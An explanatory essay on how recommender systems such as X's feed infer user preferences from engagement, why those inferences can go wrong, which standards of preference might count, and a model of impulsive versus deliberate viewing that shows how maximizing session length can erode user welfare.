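# How recommender systems mistake what their users want, and how the mistake can be detected

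## How a recommender infers what a person wants, and where the inference can fail

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular person, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service's front page, or related products in an online shop. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, date the broad commercial use of these systems to the late 1990s and name Amazon as an early adopter. People rarely tell a recommender what they want, so it infers this from clicks, viewing time, ratings and similar data. The inference can be wrong even when everyone involved means well.

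In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes a person whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads everything about the disease, watches explainer videos and opens headlines that promise new treatments. Then the results are reassuring, and both friends move on. The feed may keep returning to the illness, because two weeks of worried reading leave the same record as a lasting interest. The person's end (what they were trying to achieve by means of the videos) was to understand what a friend was facing, but the system inferred a taste for medical content. A wrong inference about a person's ends, or about their preferences (which options they rank above which others), is a misidentification.

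### From behaviour to a ranked list

A recommender infers what a person wants from a log of engagement, meaning measurable interactions with items such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Most of the log is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference although the person did not intend it as a message, such as letting a video run to the end. Explicit feedback is something a person does to tell the system what they think, such as giving a film three stars or tapping "not interested". A like falls somewhere in between, since people often mean it for the author of the post rather than the software. Implicit feedback is much easier to collect than explicit feedback, and in its simplest form it fits into one large table. In *Robust Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via Eliminating the Effects of Unexpected Behaviors*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues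 (2021) give each user a row and each item a column. A cell holds a 1 if the log contains an interaction between that user and that item, and a 0 otherwise.

The system uses the log to build an inferred profile, its estimate of the person's interests. A profile can be made of words, but the social network X uses numbers. In the notes to the feed code it released in May, X (2026) describes two models. One turns a person's characteristics and engagement history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The posts whose numbers best match the person's become candidates for the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026, adds that each person's numbers combine a lasting component with recent behaviour. Two weeks of unusual reading should therefore change the feed without erasing the influence of earlier behaviour.

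Recommenders infer much of what a person wants from other people's behavior. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, says that most social media systems estimate how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post. For example, someone who watches three gardening videos gets recommendations based on what other viewers of gardening videos watched next.

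Next the system narrows the field. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the version of the code that X released in 2025. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers some 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters before and after the ranking step remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that look unsafe. For each remaining post a model predicts how this particular user will react. The May 2026 notes list fifteen possible reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and tapping "not interested". The last step before ranking is to combine the predictions into a single score:

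S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the operator gives that reaction. Reactions that suggest dislike have negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The 2026 releases still used a weighted sum but cut the weight of a reply to 5.0 and left a like at 0.5. A small invented example, with only likes and replies, shows how much these weights matter.

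| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 10% | 0.320 | 0.150 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 30% | 0.218 | 0.175 |

Post A ranks first under the older weight and post B ranks first under the newer one, although the user and the predictions are the same in both columns. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what that reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects a common mistake in popular commentary by explaining that the weights apply to probabilities for one viewer, not to the number of likes a post has already collected.

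X then lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the list, and mixes in advertisements. Other platforms may subtract points for probable clickbait or low-quality news, as in a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, so engagement is not all that counts. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where X's running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release, which limits what outsiders can check. The order of the steps is therefore more certain than the exact numbers.

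X lists fifteen reactions to a post, and none of them is being glad, an hour later, to have seen it. The reactions are a proxy, a measurable substitute for something the operator cannot observe. Explicit feedback comes closer to measuring what the user wants, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, since users could improve their feeds by spending a little time on it. But the ranking score uses the predicted probability that the user will tap "not interested", and the tap is one more piece of evidence for that prediction. Trattner notes something similar about the controls that Meta announced for Facebook in October 2026, which accept requests in the user's own words and combine them with the existing signals.

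All of this depends on a history, which new users and new items don't have. Engineers call this problem cold start. By the blogger's account, X lets one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, rise to around fifteenth place in a feed, where it can collect reactions. The code also contains an option, off by default, that all but removes posts by strangers from the feeds of brand-new users until the system has more information about those users.

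### Three ways to end up at cross-purposes

A recommender can work against its user because its operator wants something else. Jannach and Bauer give the example of a hotel-booking platform that takes a percentage commission, which gives it a reason to promote the hotels that pay the most, even if others suit the traveller better. A recommender can also change what its user wants. Li and Gao cite 2013 work by Adomavicius and colleagues in which recommendations acted as anchors, pulling people's own ratings towards those the system had predicted. Finally, a recommender can wrongly infer what its user wants.

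A recommender can mistake what a person wants even when its maker has no conflict of interest with that person. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The maker sells the pantry like any other appliance and profits only if the owner enjoys it for years. The pantry keeps milk in stock and occasionally orders a sample of something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and had kept it in check by having only a few small bags in the house. Because the pantry infers what the owner wants from what they eat, it orders more and more large bags as the Doritos disappear, and the owner ends up eating far more of them than they want to.

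Users can't tell from the recommendations alone whether a system has misjudged what they want or is deliberately serving the operator's interests, since both could produce the same recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the diagnosis depends on the operator's goal. If the goal is only to maximise engagement, then predicting engagement is the whole task and the system has made no error in the operator's terms, but the same predictions may be a very poor guide if the goal is the user's satisfaction. The causes can also overlap in practice, because a mistaken recommendation, repeated often enough, might produce the taste that the system had wrongly inferred.

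### Where the inference goes wrong

Several different faults can produce a misidentification, and more than one can be present in the same feed.

- The system may have too few observations, either because the user is new or because a long-standing user has seldom touched this kind of item.
- The record is selective, because people can react only to what the system has shown them.
- One signal can have several causes: as Trattner observes, people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true.
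- The system's categories may be too coarse for the aim, as when a reader wants to keep the local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, and the software does not separate the source from the subject and the style.
- The aim may have been temporary or may have changed, which happens in the course of any purchase, since a shopper wants to see alternatives early on and perhaps accessories later.
- The person may not endorse their own behaviour, like the reader who clicks on celebrity gossip and would rather not be someone who does.
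- Another person may have used the account, so that a child's cartoons end up in a parent's profile.

Brown shows how little a recommender can learn from a single trace of behavior. A user scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught their eye, though they have no preference between the two. They may think it a waste of time and wish they had watched the one they skipped, or they may think both a waste of time and want something else. They may not have been watching, because their spouse had started talking. Or they may have watched it because they hated it. The log entry is the same in all six cases, but showing the user more such videos is clearly right only in the first.

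Brown concludes that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, a person's preferences about their own preferences. That seems right for a single view, but over hundreds of views the six explanations become somewhat easier to tell apart, because they leave different patterns in the data. A talkative spouse interrupts at random, during good videos and bad ones, so the effect should largely average out. Hate-watching involves the same sort of video every time, so it looks more like a settled taste the longer it goes on.

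Attempts to remove misleading entries from a person's record are hard to evaluate when the test relies on the same record. Chen and colleagues trained a model to detect and discount stray behaviour, such as an accidental click, a gift for a friend, or a businessman's purchase of a baby T-shirt for his son. The model put the correct item among its top ten suggestions about 3.6% more often, in relative terms, than an earlier model did. But the test defined the correct item as whatever the person interacted with last, so if that was another gift, it counted as the person's taste.

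Facebook's news feed has reflected behaviour that its users do not endorse. A 2022 audit by Agan and others, reported by Kleinberg and colleagues, found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after allowing for how much the content interested the user. In India the same pattern appeared between Hindus and Muslims. When the researchers asked them directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the pattern, and people take longer to decide whom to befriend than which post to click. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed and the friend suggestions differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone is weak evidence, but together with the laboratory result it makes hasty clicking a plausible cause. *Human bias in algorithm design*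 (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the algorithms in such cases are accurate, and that the failures come from psychological biases in the behaviour they learn from.

### Scarce data and misread data

Whether enough data will lead a recommender to infer correctly what a person wants depends on the fault in its inference, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether a certain viewer is a horror fan. One viewer in ten is, so the service starts with an estimate of 10%. It assumes that fans finish 90% of the horror films they start and that other people finish 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which here start at 1 to 9. Each horror film the viewer finishes multiplies the odds by 3, the ratio of the two finishing rates (0.9 ÷ 0.3).

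| Horror films finished | Odds that the viewer is a fan | The service's estimate | Correct estimate if non-fans also finish 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% | 10% |

If the assumed rates are right, the service's only problem is too little data. Before the first film, it treats a devoted horror fan like anybody else, which is a small example of the cold-start problem. After one film its estimate is still only 25%, but three more finished films largely correct it. Each film the viewer abandons divides the odds that they are a fan by 7, because non-fans abandon 70% of these films and fans abandon 10%. If a non-fan finished three films out of ten, the service's estimate would be very close to zero.

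Now suppose that non-fans also finish 90% of horror films, perhaps because the films start automatically, a partner chooses them, or people dislike leaving a story unfinished. A finished film is then equally likely from a fan or a non-fan, so the ratio is 1 and the correct estimate stays at 10% however many films the viewer finishes. But the service still assumes that non-fans finish only 30%, so its estimate rises from 10% to 90% after four finished films. Even after nine finished films and one abandoned one, a typical run for a non-fan under the true rates, its estimate is 99.7%. More data helps when there is too little of it, but here it makes the error worse, because the service interprets every new observation using the same wrong assumption and its estimate moves closer to certainty as the data accumulate. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "More data alone is not a solution."

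A careful service might notice that its assumptions predict viewers will finish 36% of the horror films they start, while the logged rate would be 90%. It could resolve the discrepancy by raising its estimate of the finishing rate for non-fans to 90%, which is the true rate, or by concluding that practically everyone is a horror fan. Both changes fit the completion data perfectly, so collecting more of it would not help the service choose between them.

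Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking a small sample of people what they want, in a way that draws out their considered preferences, and using the answers to learn how behaviour relates to those preferences. Surveys cost more than logs, but the service does not need to ask everybody, because it can extend what it learns to similar users and similar items. In the horror example, a few hundred answers would be enough to show that fans and non-fans finish these films at the same rate. This assumes that the preferences people state on reflection are the ones that should count, which philosophers dispute. The service would then have to stop treating completion as evidence. Its estimate for the viewer who finished four films would fall from 90% back to 10%, and it would need some other signal, perhaps what the viewer searches for, to learn about that viewer's taste for horror.

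## Philosophical arguments about which preferences count

In the horror example, a survey can correct the streaming service's estimate only if what viewers say about their taste is true. An inference about what users want can be mistaken only if there is a correct answer, and there are at least five candidates for that answer. These often coincide, but they differ in the following invented case.

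Most evenings a father opens a video app to find something to cook, because he wants his family to eat dinner together. He ends up watching eating contests until it is too late to cook, and orders pizza. When asked in the app what he would like to see, he ticks "healthy recipes", although he finds those videos dull and closes them within seconds. The app has never shown him videos of ten-minute dinners made from leftovers. If it did, and he were less tired, he would choose them on most nights and keep the contests for Fridays. He is also slightly ashamed of watching the contests, and wishes he enjoyed cooking.

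| Standard | What settles the right answer | What the app should show him |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | What he picks from the options in front of him | Eating contests |
| Stated preference | What he reports when asked | Healthy recipes |
| Considered preference | What he would choose with adequate information, better options and enough self-control | Ten-minute dinners, and a contest on Fridays |
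| Second-order preference | Which desires he wants to have | Fewer contests, and videos that might lead him to enjoy cooking |
| The end behind the choice | What he is trying to achieve | Whatever gets dinner on the table, perhaps a shopping list and no video |

If the app infers that he wants eating contests, it is right by the first standard and wrong by the other four.

The table's definition of considered preference comes from Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents ...*. They observe that many people deplore the outrage in online debate and still engage with posts that provoke it, perhaps because they underestimate the cumulative harm, have nothing better to read, or give in to an impulse. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon similarly appeal to what users would want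 to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Nobody can observe such a choice directly, because those conditions seldom hold.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces the hypothetical chooser with a real one, the same person at a later date. Its measure of reflective endorsement is

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a chosen later time T, and D is the degree to which the person then supports what happened. A researcher could at least ask the later person. But the recommendations may have helped to form the preferences that now judge them. After a year of eating contests the father might no longer care about family dinners, and might approve of the whole year. The verdict also depends on T, since he could feel differently the next morning and ten years on.

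### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, criticise the habit of building and evaluating recommenders by what users do and ignoring what they say when the two disagree. They grant that behavioural data are plentiful and predict future behaviour very well. They also cite another researcher's conclusion, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always", but they are interested in the exceptions.

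When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the system should go by their behaviour rather than what they say. Or the user may be dissatisfied with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will reinforce it. The father's viewing log and survey answer would look the same in both cases, so a system that always trusts behaviour will be right about some users and wrong about others, with no way to tell them apart from the log. Neil Hunt of Netflix said in a 2014 talk that the company's key measure, whether people watch, could not be used to distinguish a viewer who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

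The same reasoning counts against always trusting what people say they want, since under the first possibility what they say is wrong. Evidence of whether people are satisfied with their choices, both soon afterwards and in the longer term, would distinguish the two possibilities. Ekstrand and Willemsen list satisfaction among the questions that researchers can answer only by engaging users. This evidence matters most when someone wants their future to differ from their past, for instance by eating better or giving up "hate-reads". They describe an energy-saving recommender that ranks measures by difficulty, from turning off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests ones that suit the person's ability.

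They also give a moral reason for asking users. Following Franklin's work on technology and reciprocity, they argue that people who cannot answer back can only accept or reject what a system offers. That would be a reason to consult users even if the log predicted their wishes perfectly, so it doesn't show that any particular inference is wrong.

### From choice to preference to welfare

The usual defence of recommenders is that people's choices show their preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off, so a system that predicts choices well can do its users good. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate. In their view, most of it lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and instead alludes to economic theories that decades of work in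 philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

Part of the difficulty is that "preference" has two meanings. In the first, which dates from the economist Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, a person's choices reveal their preferences, and economists often treat the preference as nothing more than the choice. The first step is then true by definition, but the fact that the father "prefers" eating contests in this sense is no reason to think they are good for him. In the second, a preference is a state of mind, such as liking one thing more than another. Satisfying preferences of this kind is more likely to do people good, but choices are only fallible evidence of them. Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that observing people's choices is not enough to infer their preferences. In Brown's example, someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether it is a well-earned reward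 or a cause of shame at having bought another pack. A defence fails if it relies on the first meaning for its first step and the second meaning for its second step.

Khosrowi and Beck doubt that recommenders use genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences. Their paper's keywords include "performativity" and "self-fulfilling prediction", terms for predictions that help bring about what they predict. If the app fills the father's screen with eating contests, he will watch them, and the log will match the prediction even if he would have preferred something else.

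Preferences may also be the wrong standard. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, recommends Sen's idea of capabilities, the things a person is really able to do or be. By that standard, the father's app would do well if it left him able to cook, whether or not he then chose to.

A recommender may help its users even if its makers lack a sound theory of welfare, just as people built useful thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat. But if Khosrowi and Beck are right, accurate prediction is not enough to show that a recommender helps.

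### Desires about desires

Brown's claim that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, from second-order ones, such as the smoker's wish not to want it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a desire he would rather not have. Brown adds the case of a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would rather be a painter, which her employment record would not show.

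A viewing log has the same gap. Many of its entries also record behavior that is barely deliberate, such as looking at a flashy video for a few seconds.

Brown's "cannot" is too strong for behaviour in general, because people sometimes act to control their own desires. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown reports, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using the limits into the final weeks, without any incentive. Someone who locks an app at ten every evening reveals a second-order preference by acting on it. Brown's argument is much stronger when applied to clicks and viewing time, which recommenders mostly learn from.

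Another difficulty is explaining why second-order desires should take priority. The father's shame about eating contests may be snobbery, and on reflection he might wish he were less ashamed. That wish would be a third-order preference, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) allows any number of levels. A desire is therefore not authoritative just because it is higher up. Frankfurt's answer is that people make a desire their own by deciding to identify with it. If so, a recommender may have nothing to infer until the person has decided.

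### Aspirational answers, and answers that the question creates

Many economists and designers distrust the obvious remedy, which is to ask people what they want. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford sets out the standard case against relying on the answers. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy online. Stafford thinks this case is only partly right. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen goes further in *Watch What Users Do, Don't Listen to What They Say* (2024), advising designers to rely on observation because self-reports are biased. The father's tick beside "healthy recipes" fits the pattern, since it may express a hope, or what he thinks a good parent would say.

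A question can also create the preference it was meant to discover. Citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when someone asks. The lawyer might first want to paint after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Her answer would be sincere, but a recommender could not have found that wish the day before because it did not yet exist.

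Recommendations can also teach people about themselves. Brown reports that the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. If both services had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have had that prompt. But recommendations can mislead people about themselves as well. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she behaves like a conservative, although the system chose the posts mainly because of her neighbourhood. She then limits contact with her relatives. The risk that users will mistake a recommender's poor guess for self-knowledge is a reason to tell them what a recommendation is based on.

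### When correcting a choice becomes paternalism

A company that replaces what people choose with what they would choose under better conditions has to decide which conditions are better and guess what people would choose under them. Commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah imagined a system trained on users' considered judgments about their past viewing. Users might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the product because it had become dull. Or the judgments might come from an unrepresentative group, and the system would steer everyone else away from the mindless fun they wanted. Under such a system, the father would lose the Friday contest.

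Ranking by clicks still involves such decisions, because someone has to decide that clicks count. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the same point about voting. Somebody must first choose what people will vote on, even though some designers see voting as a neutral way to combine many users' preferences.

Some departures from momentary choice also deserve the charge of paternalism much more than others. An app that shows the father fewer contests is following his instructions if he asked for fewer, but overruling him if its designers find contests vulgar. An app that acts on its estimate of his considered preferences falls somewhere between, and is easier to defend if he can see the estimate and reject it. Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, looks for a similar middle way. On this view, people know best, but their revealed preferences are not conclusive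 evidence of what they value, so designers need another source of information.

### The objection that nobody has a measure

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender, raised a more basic objection in another comment on the same post. He did not know what Vendrov and Nixon meant when they asked why recommenders were not already aligned with users' interests. He argued that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether they were making progress. In a basic sense, he thought, Netflix's system was already aligned, since people would surely prefer its recommendations to random ones. He also did not expect much from asking users, because few of them give ratings, and they say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows. If recommendations based on what people say led more of them to cancel, he asked, would that mean their true preference was not to subscribe?

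*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) uses a fictional dialogue among executives to show how hard it is to decide which preferences count. The executives want to help people live the life they "really" want, and they must agree on a number to optimise.

But finding an error is easier than measuring alignment. A diner who ordered soup and received fish can tell that something went wrong by using the order as a standard, without an index of restaurant quality. A recommender that beats random selection has learned something about its users, but the comparison doesn't show how much it has got wrong. Another commenter replied to Sanders that YouTube's recommendations led them to spend more time there than they wanted, and proposed that, at a minimum, users should be better off with the recommender than without it.

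Sanders's best point is that Netflix earns its income from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so if people pay for what they want, the company has a reason to provide it. Subscribing is also a slower choice than clicking, and probably closer to a considered preference. But it is one decision about the whole service. If someone keeps paying to watch a single series, their subscription doesn't show whether they wanted the other recommendations. Cancellations are just as hard to interpret. If a viewer wanted more free evenings, received recommendations that helped, and then cancelled, they got what they wanted, but the company would record a loss.

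### Asking people how their preferences should change

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people which changes in their own preferences they would welcome, a question that ordinary surveys leave out. They call such second-order preferences "meta-preferences". For example, a guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they did not. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be doing that author a favour. They therefore reject proposals that simply penalise a recommender for shifting people's tastes. Causal analysis might show that the recommender caused a shift, but judging whether the shift was welcome requires knowing the person's own wishes.

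Under their proposal, the system would predict how an item might change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals. If a user disagreed, the system could treat the viewing that led to the inference as an anomaly.

This requires the system to forecast how a video will change a person, which is harder than forecasting a click. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change the meta-preferences and then obtain consent for everything else. They expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that too. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

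Users' answers about their meta-preferences have the same weaknesses as other stated preferences. The father could tick "help me enjoy cooking" just as hopefully as he ticked "healthy recipes". If he left the setting on after seeing the results for a month, that would be stronger evidence that he wants it. Many users ignore the controls that platforms offer. But Brown notes that this finding comes from existing controls, such as "see fewer posts like this", and may not hold for systems that people can talk to.

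### What a test of the inference has to specify

Most methods of evaluating a recommender depend on an assumption about which preferences count. A researcher who hides a user's latest click and has the system predict it is using momentary choice as the standard, while one who sends out a questionnaire is using stated preference. Limits that people set on their own viewing are evidence of second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own desires. To find out whether an app helped a father who wants more time with his family, a researcher would have to measure something outside the app, such as how often the family eats dinner together. An app could improve by one of these measures while getting worse by another, so a finding that a new version "understands users better" is incomplete unless the researcher says which standard was used.

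Sometimes a system misjudges a user by all five standards, as when a child's cartoons end up in a parent's profile. Researchers can therefore test for shared accounts without choosing a standard. But the standards conflict over the eating contests, so anyone who says that the app has misidentified what the father wants must say which standard they are using.

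## Mathematical models: different aims behind the same behaviour

The father's viewing log would look the same whether he enjoyed the eating contests or was too tired to stop watching them. A mathematical model can make this kind of claim precise. Researchers specify what a person wants and how the person chooses, derive the resulting behaviour, and ask whether anyone could infer the wants from that behaviour.

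*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of this kind for someone scrolling through a feed. Like the smart pantry, the platform is designed only to benefit the user, so any harm it does must come from how it interprets behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that rearranged the feed purely on the user's behalf would have the same problem, because it would use the same data.

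### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

The model represents the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If the impulsive self likes a video, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the videos that the impulsive self will make the user watch. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice rather than a finding.

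Four numbers describe the user and the feed:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self, for as long as it still wants to watch.
- W is what the same time would be worth to the person away from the app.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self still wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

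A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self still gets value from the videos. Let L be the expected number of videos in this phase. The user watches one video, and with probability q the phase continues, with another L videos expected. So L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). Each video is worth v and takes up time worth W, so the expected gain from this phase is (v − W)/(1 − q).

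The second phase begins when the deliberate self has had enough. It would like to leave, but it can do so only when the impulsive self lets go. With probability p the last video has hooked the impulsive self, in which case the user watches one more and faces the same chance again. If M is the expected number of these extra videos, M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). They are worth nothing to the deliberate self and still take up its time, so the expected loss is pW/(1 − p). Adding the phases together gives

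expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the deliberate self never opens the app and both quantities are zero. In another version by Kleinberg and colleagues, the value of videos declines steadily instead of stopping at a random moment, and the user behaves in much the same way.

When p is zero, the second term in each formula disappears, and raising q increases both session length and utility. A well-meaning platform that ignores the impulsive self can therefore reasonably treat long sessions as a sign that users are satisfied.

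### Two feeds with the same session length

Suppose that W = 1 and that the platform tests two changes to its feed.

| Feed | v | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by 40%. If the feed is harder to stop watching, the user watches ten videos they want and four they don't, and loses most of the benefit of the visit. If the feed stays interesting for longer, the user wants all fourteen videos. A platform that judges changes by average session length would rate the two as equally successful.

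These new feeds match only in their averages. About 2% of sessions on the first end after a single video, compared with 7% on the second, so someone who trusted the model could use the spread of session lengths to tell them apart. This method fails for feeds that differ only in having p and q exchanged. A session's length is the sum of the two phases, and exchanging p and q only exchanges the phases, so the probability of every possible length is unchanged and more data would not help here either. The utilities can still differ. If v = 3, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 delivers on average ten wanted videos and four unwanted ones, for a utility of 16, while a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 delivers five wanted and nine unwanted, for a utility of 1.

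The difference affects what the platform should do. Suppose it could switch off autoplay, which would reduce p to zero but make each video worth 0.5 less because of the interruption. This would lower utility from 16 to 15 on the first feed but raise it from 1 to 7.5 on the second. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that covers such cases. If two situations produce the same records but require different actions, then under any rule for choosing an action from the records, the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations add up to at most one. The rule must therefore fail at least half the time in at least one of them. The proof assumes that the observer only watches. A reliable statement from the user could distinguish the situations, and so could an intervention. If the platform switched off autoplay for a trial group,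 sessions would shrink from fourteen videos to ten on one feed and to five on the other.

### From longer sessions to none

Suppose the platform starts from the original feed and gradually makes it more moreish by raising p, holding v and q fixed. The expected session length is 10 + p/(1 − p) videos and the user's utility is 5 − p/(1 − p), so each extra video lowers utility by one unit. At p = 0.5 the session lasts 11 videos and the utility is 4. At p = 5/6 the session lasts 15 videos and the utility is zero. If p rises any further, the deliberate self expects negative utility from opening the app and stays away, so the average session drops from 15 videos to none.

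Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length along such a path always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as the user still gains something, the platform can get a longer session by raising p a little more, so it stops only when the user leaves. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user went "cold turkey", with no warning in the session lengths. The model could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

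Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. Suppose videos that are harder to put down are also somewhat better, so v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and over that range longer sessions mean a happier user. Utility falls as p increases further. It reaches zero when p is about 0.9, where the average session is nearly nineteen videos long.

A longer session can be less useful to the user even without an impulsive self. Someone who wants to mend a tap might get a utility of 6 from two clear videos (v = 4, q = 0.5), but only 3 from a drawn-out series of ten (v = 1.3, q = 0.9). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it either is more moreish than the best feed or holds the user's interest for longer with videos of lower value. If nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and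 everything is of roughly equal value, maximising session length is nearly optimal for the user. They compare such a catalogue to salad, which a party host can safely keep refilling, unlike a bowl of chips.

The number of recommendations on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking the impulsive self, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximise session length will therefore tend to show too many. But Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where such a platform would show too few. A user who is wary of being drawn in becomes choosier, and a larger selection then leads to shorter sessions and higher utility.

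### What else the platform could measure

The platform in the model has good intentions but lacks the right information, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest further data that it could collect. The obvious step is to ask users after a session how worthwhile it was. For the two feeds with fourteen-video sessions, the answers would average 1 for the moreish feed and 7 for the other. The difference would be clear even among sessions of the same length. After exactly ten videos, users of the moreish feed would on average have lost about 0.3, while users of the other would have gained 5. As in the horror example, a small survey could show where engagement is a good guide, and the platform could then rely on engagement there.

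Asking users how long they had meant to stay would give a more direct measure of p. On the moreish feed, they would say they had meant to watch ten videos, and the log would show fourteen. Regretted time is a poor target to minimise, though, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

The platform could also count how many users come back. A user whose time is worth slightly more elsewhere (W = 1.2) gets a utility of 3 from the original feed and 4.2 from the feed that stays interesting for longer. The moreish feed would give them −1.8, so they would leave. The platform would miss this if it looked only at the average session length of the remaining users, but could see it in the number of active users.

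Changes to the interface can also serve as tests. A suggested break gives the deliberate self a chance to leave, so it will affect people who are only hooked much more than people who still want to watch. If switching on autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on an assumption about what a break or autoplay does to people, which Kleinberg and colleagues say cannot come from the data alone.

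### Any goal can fit any behaviour

All these remedies rely on knowing how the two selves make their decisions. Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. An observer sees how someone acts in various situations and tries to infer the person's goal, written as a reward for each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that applied this method to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

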